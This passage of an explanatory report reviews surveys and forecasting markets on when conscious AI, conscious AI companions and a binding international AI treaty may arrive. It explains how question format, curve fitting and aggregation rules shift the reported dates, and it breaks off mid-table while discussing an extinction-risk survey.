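# Polls and Forecasts of When Conscious AI Companions and an International AI Treaty Will Arrive

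## What do these polls ask, and who runs them?

Researchers, pollsters and forecasting websites regularly ask people when artificial intelligence will reach various milestones, and such polls predate the current AI boom. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, participants answered an informal poll on when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The researcher Luke Muehlhauser later pointed out that some of them may have thought the question was partly about machine consciousness, which would have pushed their answers later.

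Most polls about the future of AI are about what AI systems will be able to do. This report covers two events that get less attention: the arrival of a conscious AI companion and a binding agreement on AI between states.

### The two events

In this report, a system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to AI researchers and US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience for both groups as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", with seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. Sentience is subjective experience that includes good or bad feelings, so a system that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient.

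Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed a recruited panel of experts and used a third term, "digital mind", for any computer system capable of subjective experience, whether a simulated brain or an AI system of the present kind. They told participants to count only digital minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human, so their dates are for a more demanding event than the first appearance of any subjective experience in a machine.

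An AI companion is an AI system that its makers design, or its users adopt, for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Pollsters can define the term much more broadly. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", but a person qualified by having used a chatbot in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 31% of these users considered their chatbot a friend. 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, which measures their impression of the software. One respondent wrote that AI does not care, "though it is good at making me feel like it does".

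A companion is conscious only if it has experiences, however conscious it seems, and its saying so would not settle the matter. On Metaculus' *Will one of the first AGI claim to be conscious?*, 233 forecasters put the chance of such a claim at 65%. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across roughly the full range of mental work.) A forecaster could be certain that an AGI will make this claim and still think the claim false.

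As of October 2026, no published poll appears to ask for the year in which a conscious AI companion will arrive. A renewed search turned up only near misses:

- The Elon University survey covers companions in detail, but its published findings contain neither a question about consciousness nor an arrival date.
- Discover's *Americans Doubt Future Popularity of Virtual Lovers* covers a YouGov poll of 2,088 US adults on technology predictions for 2036. The poll had a date and a companion, and most respondents doubted that virtual lovers would be popular by then. Popularity does not require consciousness.
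- YouGov also surveyed nearly 10,000 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong about AI romance and emotional support, as Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* recounts, again without asking when a companion would become conscious.
- Caviola and Saad come nearest from the other side. They asked experts what share of digital minds will be built specifically for social interaction with humans, and the median answer was 10%. That is a proportion, with no year attached.

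Estimating when conscious AI companions will arrive requires combining answers to questions about conscious AI in general and separate questions about companions.

An international AI treaty is a legally binding agreement between states about AI, but each question writer narrows the definition further. In one question in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, users estimate whether the United States and China will be party to an AI regulation treaty "that controls or monitors AI development". A treaty that either country stayed out of would not count. Neither would a nonbinding statement of shared aims such as the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a British summit in 2023. The date also depends on whether one counts when states sign a treaty or when it takes effect, which can be years later.

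### Whether, when and how likely

Some polls ask only about the present. In July 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, to agree or disagree that current AIs are capable of suffering. The answers don't show when, if ever, those who disagree expect AIs to become capable of suffering.

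Asking when something will happen assumes that it will happen, which some respondents doubt. Of the two 41% groups at AI@50, one gave an answer about timing and the other answered "never". Caviola and Saad asked separately how likely it is that digital minds are possible in principle (median answer 90%), that anyone will ever create one (73%), and that this will happen by particular years (65% by 2100). Dreksler and colleagues also asked a separate question about the chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience.

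Reporting when a respondent expects an event, but not how likely they think it is to happen at all, can make the event look closer than they think it is. Suppose someone gives an event an 80% chance of happening this century and says that, if it does, it is as likely to happen by 2050 as after. Their probability that it happens by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, but leaving out the condition turns their answer into "50% by 2050".

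Asking for one date causes a different problem, because some people's forecasts can't be expressed that way. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum from December 2025, had voters place AGI at one of 21 points running from 2026 to "never". They were to choose their median year, the year for which they thought earlier and later arrival equally likely. One commenter was sure that AGI by 2035 was extremely unlikely, well under one chance in 10,000, but he had no clear view of later years and couldn't choose a median. He drew random numbers instead, got 2158 and then 2083, and could think of no reason to prefer either. Because the poll accepted only a median, it couldn't record his forecast about 2035.

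People can express that sort of knowledge by assigning probabilities to different years. *Before what year will a conscious computer be built?* is a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The middle column below shows the probabilities from one snapshot, taken when only a handful of people had traded. The right-hand column adds them up.

| A conscious computer arrives | Probability | Running total |
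|---|---|---|
| before 2030 | 8% | 8% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 16% | 24% |
| 2040 to 2049 | 22% | 46% |
| 2050 to 2074 | 16% | 62% |
| 2075 to 2099 | 20% | 82% |
| never | 19% | |

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The running total is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The median is the point at which this probability passes 50%. Here that is shortly after 2050, or about 2056 if the 16% is spread evenly over its 25 years. The median doesn't show the 8% chance of arrival before 2030 or the nearly one in five chance of no arrival at all, which may well be more useful to someone deciding how urgently to prepare.

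Some forecasts don't give a median year. After the 2025 part of the Metaculus treaty question had closed as "No", 22 forecasters put the chance at 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035. These forecasts imply that the chance will reach 50% after 2035, if ever, but they don't show in which year.

"Median" can also mean the middle answer when all respondents' answers are ordered from lowest to highest, which readers easily confuse with the use above. A headline such as "experts expect conscious AI by 2050" often combines both medians. Each expert names the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, and the pollster reports the middle expert's year.

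### The instruments

**Representative opinion polls** survey ordinary adults, using a sample matched to the population. The Sentience Institute runs the recurring Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asks US adults how they see AI systems and what they expect of them. Its forecasting question begins "If you had to guess" and asks how many years from now robots or AIs will be sentient. For the companion survey, YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet users online and cut the sample to 4,031 to match census data on gender, age, race and education (Elon University, 2026). Matching makes the respondents resemble the country's population but doesn't ensure that they have a considered view on machine sentience, and the AIMS question asks only for a guess.

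**Surveys of published researchers** include those by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, which since 2016 has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when AI will reach human-level capabilities and what the consequences will be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. Dreksler and colleagues recruited 582 researchers in a similar way and added a representative sample of 825 US adults, so their survey is the one to consult for comparing researchers with the public on conscious AI. Publishing on machine learning does not make these researchers experts in the science of consciousness.

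**Recruited expert panels** are meant to fix that problem by choosing people one at a time. Caviola and Saad recruited 67 participants in February and March 2025 through research groups, professional contacts and people who had written about AI welfare. Eighteen were researchers on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, 7 were professional forecasters, and 4 claimed no specific expertise. Participants gave reasons along with their numbers. People who already take digital minds seriously are probably overrepresented, as Caviola and Saad warn.

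Respondents to all of these surveys normally answer once, and nobody scores them on whether the event happens when they predicted. Caviola and Saad did check how well participants predicted one another's answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) differs in that it surveys the same experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) in successive waves, which shows how their views change. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares the same experts' answers between waves and finds that the share who thought AI most likely to become "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. For AGI, the Institute asked panelists how likely it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they expect that agreement if it happens.

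**Open forum polls** are the cheapest kind to run. Anyone who visits the page can vote, and the person who posted *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* suspected that people working on AI had been more likely to vote. Voters can usually change their answers while a poll is open, and in *Three polls*, Tremlett (2025) told them it was fine to vote on "vibes" and change their minds later. Nobody scores the answers for accuracy. The comments can be more useful than the totals because they show how voters understood the question. Under the July 2026 polls, one user reported changing an answer considerably after learning that he had misread the statement. According to *What is the alignment community thinking*, Brazilek and colleagues had first put their statements to 14 researchers, who answered privately on an 11-point scale so that the forum's votes could not influence them.

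In a **Delphi exercise**, respondents are meant to influence each other. Experts answer in rounds, see what others said and may revise their answers, in the hope that they will converge or at least learn why they differ. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* is a loose version with an open invitation. The organisers published selected comments every few weeks and let earlier respondents update their answers. They stress that it is not an opinion poll. One question asked for the date by which AGI would be 50% likely, and a participant suggested also asking for the 20% and 80% dates to show how uncertain people were. Nobody scores the answers here either, and respondents may come to agree without becoming more accurate.

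**Forecasting platforms** also score their users' predictions. On Metaculus, anyone can register, post probabilities or dates on questions with written conditions for settling them, and revise their forecasts at will. A forecast stands until the user replaces it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the score averages over the whole life of the question, so leaving an outdated forecast in place can lower the score. The basic rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the user gave to what actually happened. Under this rule, users get the highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, suppose a user believes an event is 80% likely. On the site's rescaled version of the rule, a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 28. A forecast of 90% would earn 85 or lose 232, reducing the expected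 gain to about 21.

These forecasts can be scored only if someone can eventually determine what happened. Careful wording mostly solves this problem for a treaty, but it is much harder to determine whether an AI is conscious. Forecasters would also have to wait a long time to be rewarded for a correct forecast about 2100.

**Play-money markets** use a price instead of a formula to set the probability. On Manifold, a trader who thinks 16% is too low can buy, which raises the probability, and can sell later after a change of mind. Traders gain or lose the site's currency instead of receiving a score. *Long list of AI questions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, contrasts the explicit and rigorous questions that Metaculus looks for with Manifold's "anything goes" attitude. The conscious-computer market is stricter than that, since it depends on a public declaration by at least ten experts with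 doctorates in relevant fields. A companion market, *In what year will a conscious computer be built?*, explains that the rule exists because there is no universally accepted test of consciousness. The table above therefore forecasts when at least ten such experts will sign a declaration. The market also has so few traders that one person with a modest stake can move the price a long way.

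## How is a date drawn from each respondent and combined into a group forecast?

Pollsters usually ask each respondent for a few probabilities or years, fit a curve to the answers, and combine everyone's curves into a group forecast. Some skip the curves and use the raw answers. Each step involves choices, some of which move the forecast date by decades.

### Two ways to ask

In a fixed-year question, the pollster asks how likely the event is to have happened by specified years, such as 2034. In a fixed-probability question, the pollster asks by what year the event will reach specified probabilities, such as 50%. Respondents with a definite cumulative distribution in mind would give consistent answers to both, but few people have one, and the two formats often produce different forecasts.

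Dreksler and colleagues gave each respondent one format or the other. These are the median answers on when AI systems will have subjective experience:

| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-year format** | | |
| probability for 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| **Fixed-probability format** | | |
| 10% likely by | 2030 | 2030 |
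| 50% likely by | 2050 | 2050 |
| 90% likely by | 2100 | 2075 |

Nobody in the fixed-year group named a 50% year, so a reader who wants one has to interpolate, most simply by drawing a straight line between the last two medians. For the researchers, that line rises 45 percentage points in 66 years. Getting from 25% to 50% takes about 37 years, so the line crosses 50% near 2071. The researchers who received the fixed-probability format gave a median of 2050, which is 21 years earlier. For the US adults, the line crosses 50% in 2078, while the median from the fixed-probability format was again 2050.

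Interpolation can't explain all of the difference between the two formats. The researchers' median probability for 2100 was 70% in one format, but in the other their median year for reaching 90% was 2100. The US adults' answers are even further apart, with 60% by 2100 in one format and 90% by 2075 in the other.

One likely reason is that fixed-probability respondents could not answer "never". A fixed-year respondent who thought AI systems would never have subjective experience could enter 0% for every year, but a fixed-probability respondent with the same belief had to name a year and so could not answer truthfully. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the fixed-probability forecasts earlier and less reliable. The problem also affects people who are unsure. In a separate question, the US adults' median probability of "never" was 25%, so at least half of them gave the event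 at most a 75% chance of ever happening. Someone with that belief could not truthfully name a year by which the event was 90% likely.

Assuming that the event will happen makes the forecast simpler but leaves out the chance of "never". The average researcher put 29% on "never", so a 50% chance of the event by a given date under this assumption would fall to about 36% once "never" is included.

Drawing a line through medians has a problem of its own. Suppose three researchers give these probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100:

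- 0%, 25% and 30%
- 1%, 5% and 70%
- 20%, 60% and 95%

The medians are 1%, 25% and 70%, as in the real survey, but nobody in this small group gave all three answers. The 25% comes from a person who doubts that the event will happen this century, and the 70% from one who thinks it very unlikely before 2034. If each person's probability rises in a straight line between the years in the question, the person who answered 5% and 70% reaches 50% around 2080, one of the others reaches it in the early 2030s, and the third does not reach it before 2100. The middle respondent's date is therefore 2080, nine years later than the 2071 from the line through the medians.

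The AI Impacts surveys also show a format effect. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 34 years among researchers who received fixed years, but after 17 years among those who received fixed probabilities. The fixed-year format had also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. That is reasonable, but the resulting date falls between two quite different forecasts.

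### Drawing a curve through three answers

An analyst needs a full curve for each person to combine the formats or to read off a year that the pollster didn't ask about. Respondents type three numbers and never see the curve, which the analyst later chooses so that it passes through or close to those numbers.

Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and can have a long tail into the future. It has two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the time scale. For a respondent who has given probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, a computer tries different settings until it finds the curve F with the smallest total squared error:

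(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two of a respondent's answers, but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey data and found that when the curve couldn't match all three, it tended to fit two well and miss the third badly. One respondent had put 90% on an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Squared error treats this as a small miss because the two percentages are less than ten points apart, even though the curve nearly eliminates the respondent's 10% chance that the event won't happen by then. Adamczewski prefers a logarithmic penalty, which grows steeply when the curve gets close to 0% or 100% and the respondent's answer doesn't.

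He also replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three answers. The group forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable and the bad ones had little effect when combined with more than a thousand others. The poor fits matter much more for estimating what a particular respondent believes.

Dreksler and colleagues dropped their planned gamma curves for the same reason and tried four more flexible families one after another. They accepted a curve if it came within one year of each answer, or within one percentage point for one of the families. The first family fit the answers of 66% of respondents. No family fit the answers of 109 people, about 9%, so the fitted results exclude them.

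Many different curves can pass through a respondent's three answers, and one of the four families of curves has twelve adjustable numbers. A fixed-year respondent gave no information about the years between 2034 and 2100, so the curve's height in 2050 depends a good deal on the mathematical form of the chosen family.

This helps to explain why Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats when they compared fitted curves. They took the 50% year from each person's curve and tested whether one format tended to produce later years than the other. The p-value was .882, so a gap at least as large as the one they saw would be very common even if the format made no difference. On the straight line used above, the researchers' probability in 2050 is 36%. The fitted fixed-year curves mostly rise faster before 2050 and flatten afterwards, and the median researcher's curve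 reaches 49% in 2050. The gap between 2071 and 2050 is therefore largely a result of using a straight line instead of a fitted curve.

The formats still disagree away from the 50% mark. These are the average probabilities from the fitted curves, with researchers and US adults taken together:

| | Fixed-year format | Fixed-probability format |
|---|---|---|
| by 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| by 2034 | 38% | 28% |
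| by 2050 | 50% | 53% |
| by 2080 | 61% | 71% |

People who received fixed probabilities produced steeper curves, with less chance of early arrival and less chance of a long wait. The average curves cross shortly before 2050, close to the 50% level, and the test compared only the 50% years. The two formats give noticeably different chances of conscious AI within a decade. Fitting curves also does not always make the 50% years agree, since the 34 and 17 years in the AI Impacts survey come from fitted curves too.

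The exclusions may also have biased the forecast. Before fitting curves, Dreksler and colleagues removed years of 9999 or later, sets of probabilities that fell over time, and respondents with fewer than three usable answers. Some respondents may have typed 9999 to mean "never", which the form didn't offer. In the fixed-year format, the researchers' median for 2034 is 25% in the raw answers and 30% in the fitted curves, which suggests that the excluded respondents were generally more doubtful than those who were kept.

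### Combining people

Once every respondent has a curve, there are two common ways to get a group date. The mean rule averages the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the event has happened by year t, and there are n respondents, the group curve is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the group's date is the first year in which F(t) reaches 50%. The median rule finds each person's own 50% year first, T₁ to Tₙ, and takes the middle one:

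T = median(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

A person whose curve never reaches 50% counts as later than everyone who has a date.

Here are three invented respondents. Ruth expects the event fairly soon, Omar expects it somewhat later, and Ines thinks it will probably never happen. The last column gives the probability that the event ever happens.

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2080 | 2100 | ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
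| Ruth | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Omar | 4% | 24% | 50% | 65% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Ines | 0% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 15% |
| **Average** | 8% | 25% | 41% | 50% | 60% | 65% | 69% |

The mean rule gives a group date of 2060. Under the median rule, the individual dates are 2040, 2050 and "never", so the group date is 2050. The respondents' answers are the same in both calculations, so the ten-year difference comes from the choice of rule.

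The rules also respond differently to changes in Ines's answers. If she lowered all her probabilities to zero, the mean rule's date would move to about 2064, while the median rule would still give 2050. The median would also stay at 2050 if she instead raised her chance of the event ever happening to 45%, because it depends on which side of the middle she is on, not how far away she is. This protects the result from extreme answers, but it also hides a sceptical minority. If two more people joined with the same views as Ines, the median would jump from 2050 to "never".

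An analyst can also take the median probability at every year instead of the median of the 50% years. Adamczewski points out that this produces the same curve. The median probability reaches 50% in the year when half the group has passed 50%, which is also the middle person's 50% year. This works only if the analyst has everyone's probability for every year. The line from 25% to 70% didn't meet that condition, because it joined medians from two years and guessed at the 66 years between them.

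Averaging the years themselves works badly. Ines has no 50% year to include, and if the form required one and she wrote 3000, the average of 2040, 2050 and 3000 would be 2363. A similar distortion appears in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked some respondents how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation. Their median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000.

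Some forecasting researchers recommend averaging odds. This means converting each probability p into the odds p/(1 − p), multiplying the n respondents' odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back into a probability. The advantage is that confident forecasts count for more. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, one of 1% and 10% and the other of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary averages are almost the same, 5.5% and 5.05%, although 0.1% is a much stronger claim than 1%. Averaging the odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%.

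This rule fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. Ines's 0% for 2030 would make the group forecast for that year 0%, whatever Ruth and Omar thought. Survey respondents often give such answers. An analyst can cap them, for instance by treating everything below 1% as 1%, but the result then depends largely on the cap. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average in the AI Impacts data behaves roughly like averaged odds with caps at 10% and 90%. He considers that a severe restriction, since the survey asked for the years at which the event would be 10% and 90% likely.

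### A curve that stops short of 100%

Ines's curve levels off at 15%, because she puts the other 85% on "never". For someone who puts a probability q on "never", the curve can be written as

F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

where G is an ordinary curve that rises to 100% and describes when the event happens if it happens. The average curve for a group levels off at 100% minus the group's average probability of "never", which here is 69%. It therefore has a 50% year but no 80% year. If the average probability of "never" were above 50%, the mean rule would give no date at all.

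The curve families in the two surveys don't allow for the possibility that the event never happens. The gamma distribution and the four families that Dreksler and colleagues tried all eventually rise to 100%. Dreksler and colleagues asked about "never" in a separate question, and their fitting procedure uses only the three dated answers. If a respondent believes "10% by 2100 and probably never", the fitted curve puts the remaining 90% in later centuries. This may make little difference up to 2100, but further out the curve assigns a high probability to an event that the respondent doesn't expect to happen.

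Leaving out people who have no 50% year is worse. Without Ines, an analyst would average only Ruth and Omar and get about 2046, instead of 2060 for all three. That forecast would come only from people who expect the event, and the analyst would need to say so.

Dreksler and colleagues' separate "never" question allows a rough check. In the fixed-year format, researchers gave an average probability of 61% for arrival by 2100 and 29% for "never", which leaves about 10% for arrival after 2100. This calculation doesn't work with medians, because the two medians may belong to different people. The median was 70% for arrival by 2100 and 10% for "never", but this doesn't show that researchers as a group put 20% on the years after 2100.

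### One survey, two analyses

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much these choices matter together. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers and took the mean of the curves. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*. The published 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though the two events sound nearly identical.

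Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, used curves that match each respondent's answers exactly, and took the median instead of the mean. The table compares the results, using only figures from his recalculation, which puts the occupation date at 2110.

| Question and method | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
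| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The average forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because many respondents, like Ines, gave full automation of occupations a very low probability even in the distant future. Their curves keep the average below 80% for centuries after most of the others have passed it. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so an average in the middle describes almost no one's view. The median is less sensitive to the far cluster, so it starts rising later than the mean and then overtakes it.

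Part of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the answers about occupations, which are much later whatever the method. The title of Grilo's (2025) Effective Altruism Forum post on the reanalysis, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, therefore gives the later date too much credit by suggesting that it is a correction. Adamczewski thinks a combined figure gives a fairer picture because people who cite the survey tend to pick the task date. Of the seven citing articles he found that gave either date, six gave only the task date. He is much less sure about the median, calling the mean "a reasonable option" and rating his confidence that the median is an improvement as very low.

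He advises more firmly against reporting a single year, because a statement like "AI researchers expect full automation by 2073" leaves out how wide the forecast is. He suggests giving two points on the curve, such as unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. Even in a very short summary, he would still give the range from 2048 to 2103 rather than the year in the middle. The case for reporting a range is at least as strong for conscious AI. Dreksler and colleagues' fixed-probability format produced a median year of 2050, but the median year for a 10% chance was 2030 and, among researchers, the median year for a 90% chance was 2100.

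Two points on a group curve don't show how much respondents disagree, so Adamczewski also reports the middle half of the individual respondents' probabilities. For 2048, a quarter of respondents were below 1% and a quarter were above 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. One reader of Grilo's post thought that anyone who was 100% sure of full automation by 2103 could hardly be an expert, and Grilo agreed that those respondents were overconfident. That judgment calls for some caution because nobody was asked about 2103. The figures come from the fitted curves, and a curve that has to pass through an answer of 100% for an earlier year stays at 100% afterward.

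### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide group curve can mean that each respondent is unsure or that the respondents are sure of different dates. For example, two forecasters might both expect the event around 2050, with a standard deviation of 20 years. In a second pair, one person might be certain of 2030 and the other of 2070. Each pair's combined forecast has an average of 2050 and a standard deviation of 20 years. But only the second pair disagrees, so at least one of those two people must be badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out why their forecasts differ.

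Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance. Variance is the standard deviation squared, and for an averaged curve in which everyone has equal weight

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The average of the individual variances measures how unsure people are, and the variance of the means measures how much they disagree. Their sum is 400 + 0 for the pair who both expect 2050, and 0 + 400 for the pair with certain forecasts.

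*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring expert survey. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Each expert gave a median and the values they thought the share had a 25% and a 75% chance of not exceeding. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's three numbers and averaged the curves. The median expert forecast was 18%, and the middle half of the averaged curve ran from 7% to 35%. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 47%. Across all the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, the figures were 49% and 51%. Murphy and colleagues point out that the tails of these curves are extrapolated, because the experts gave no values outside their 25% and 75% points.

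The even split can't simply be applied to conscious AI. The LEAP figure comes from quantities, such as a share of work hours, that everyone agrees will have some value in 2030, whereas conscious AI may never arrive. If a respondent puts any probability on "never", the expected arrival date and its variance are not finite, so the formula can't be used. One can still measure disagreement about a given year. In the fixed-year format, the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues gave an average probability of 61% for 2100, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, which is large for a scale that runs from 0% to 100%.

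Grace and colleagues drew a different kind of band around their average curve, a 95% confidence interval, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of disagreement. It shows how far the average might move if they surveyed another sample of the same size, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Respondents' views had not converged between 2022 and 2023, but the interval was narrower in 2023 because many more people took part. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

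Averaging can also make a forecast too wide. If each expert's curve is about as wide as it should be, the average adds the experts' disagreement to uncertainty they had already allowed for. Murphy and colleagues therefore present their averaged curves as a picture of expert opinion and warn that averaging is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends several results about such averages ("linear pools") from squared error to a broad family of scoring rules, so researchers can study disagreement with measures other than variance.

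### The community forecast on Metaculus

Metaculus has no fitting step. For date questions, users shape the whole probability curve themselves and can leave some of the probability beyond the last date on the scale. For yes-or-no questions, they enter a percentage.

Because people forecast at different times, the site also has to decide how much an old forecast should count. According to Metaculus' help pages, the site keeps only each user's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. With 100 forecasters, the ten newest forecasts carry more than two-fifths of the total weight. The group forecast can therefore change after news without everyone returning to the site, but the most recent forecasters also have a good deal of influence over it.

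The site uses both rules. For a date question, the community forecast is the weighted average of the users' curves, so people who expect a very late date or none at all lower the combined curve, as Ines did. For a yes-or-no question, it is the weighted median, with half the weight on either side. The treaty forecasts for 2030 and 2035 came from separate yes-or-no questions, so the person at the median may differ between them. With only 22 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 40 times as much as the oldest.

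## How much do wording and answer format move the date?

Wording can move a forecast by decades, even before anyone fits a curve to the answers. For example, the AI Impacts questions about tasks and occupations produced dates about 70 years apart. For very small probabilities, changing both the answer format and the examples people saw shrank the answers by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Every task or every occupation

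In 2023, Grace and colleagues put the question about tasks to 1,714 AI researchers and the one about occupations to 774. Both groups were to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They were also to forecast what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. AI Impacts had asked both questions in two earlier rounds, and these are the years in which the group forecasts reached 50%:

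| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap appeared in all three rounds, which had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents according to AI Impacts, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. It is also much wider at 50% probability than at 10%. In the 2023 round, the forecast reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, a gap of only ten years.

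The order of the dates is also odd. If an occupation is a complex task or a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the occupation date should be no later than the task date. In the comments on the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the critic attributed the 69-year gap to little more than swapping "tasks" for "occupations". One of the panel report's authors replied that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. A respondent might think that a machine could do each part of a surgeon's work but not run an operation from start to finish.

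Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. One is that they told only the task group to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, so respondents who fear a war or an economic collapse would give later dates for occupations.

A rough calculation suggests that the tasks question's assumption of undisrupted science explains little of the gap. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 answers, the probability for tasks reaches 50% in 2047, while the probability for occupations has reached only 20% by 2051. If the two events were the same, the probability of undisrupted science multiplied by 50% could be no more than 20%, so science could have at most a 40% chance of continuing undisrupted. Respondents would have to be extremely pessimistic, putting the chance of a major disruption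 within three decades at 60% or more.

The other difference is what respondents had just been thinking about. The occupation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for that one. They forecast the automation of all occupations only after considering this very hard case.

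This explanation seems more promising, but it doesn't show that the later date is biased. All occupations are automatable only once the last one is, so respondents should be thinking about the hardest case. The same is true of tasks, and people who went straight to "every task" may have pictured typical tasks rather than the hardest ones. To separate the effect of asking about occupations from the effect of the lead-in, a pollster would have to ask about occupations without the lead-in, or about tasks with a similar one. Respondents' own accounts would also help, and the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire had an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the occupation questions.

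In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also approached the timing of human-level AI in a third way. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This projection concerns one research area at a time and ignores any acceleration, so it isn't a forecast of the same event. But it is much closer to the task date than to the occupation date, which is some reason to think the occupation date is the unusual one.

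The choice of which date to publish therefore matters a good deal. Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that researchers expected a 50% chance of human-level AI in 37 years, but noted that the figure was biased because it left out the answers about occupations.

A lead-in would probably have the opposite effect in a poll on conscious AI, because a single conscious system would be enough, whereas full automation requires every occupation to be automated. Asking respondents to consider several ways of building conscious AI, such as simulated brains, robots and chatbots, might remind them of one they had overlooked and lead them to give earlier dates.

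### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest format effect comes from a survey about human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters debated and forecast threats to humanity. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the results. The Institute also surveyed 912 members of the public. According to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the Institute, they were college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States.

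The Institute first asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample had to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. Before answering, they saw ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming a US president. The median answers were:

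| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
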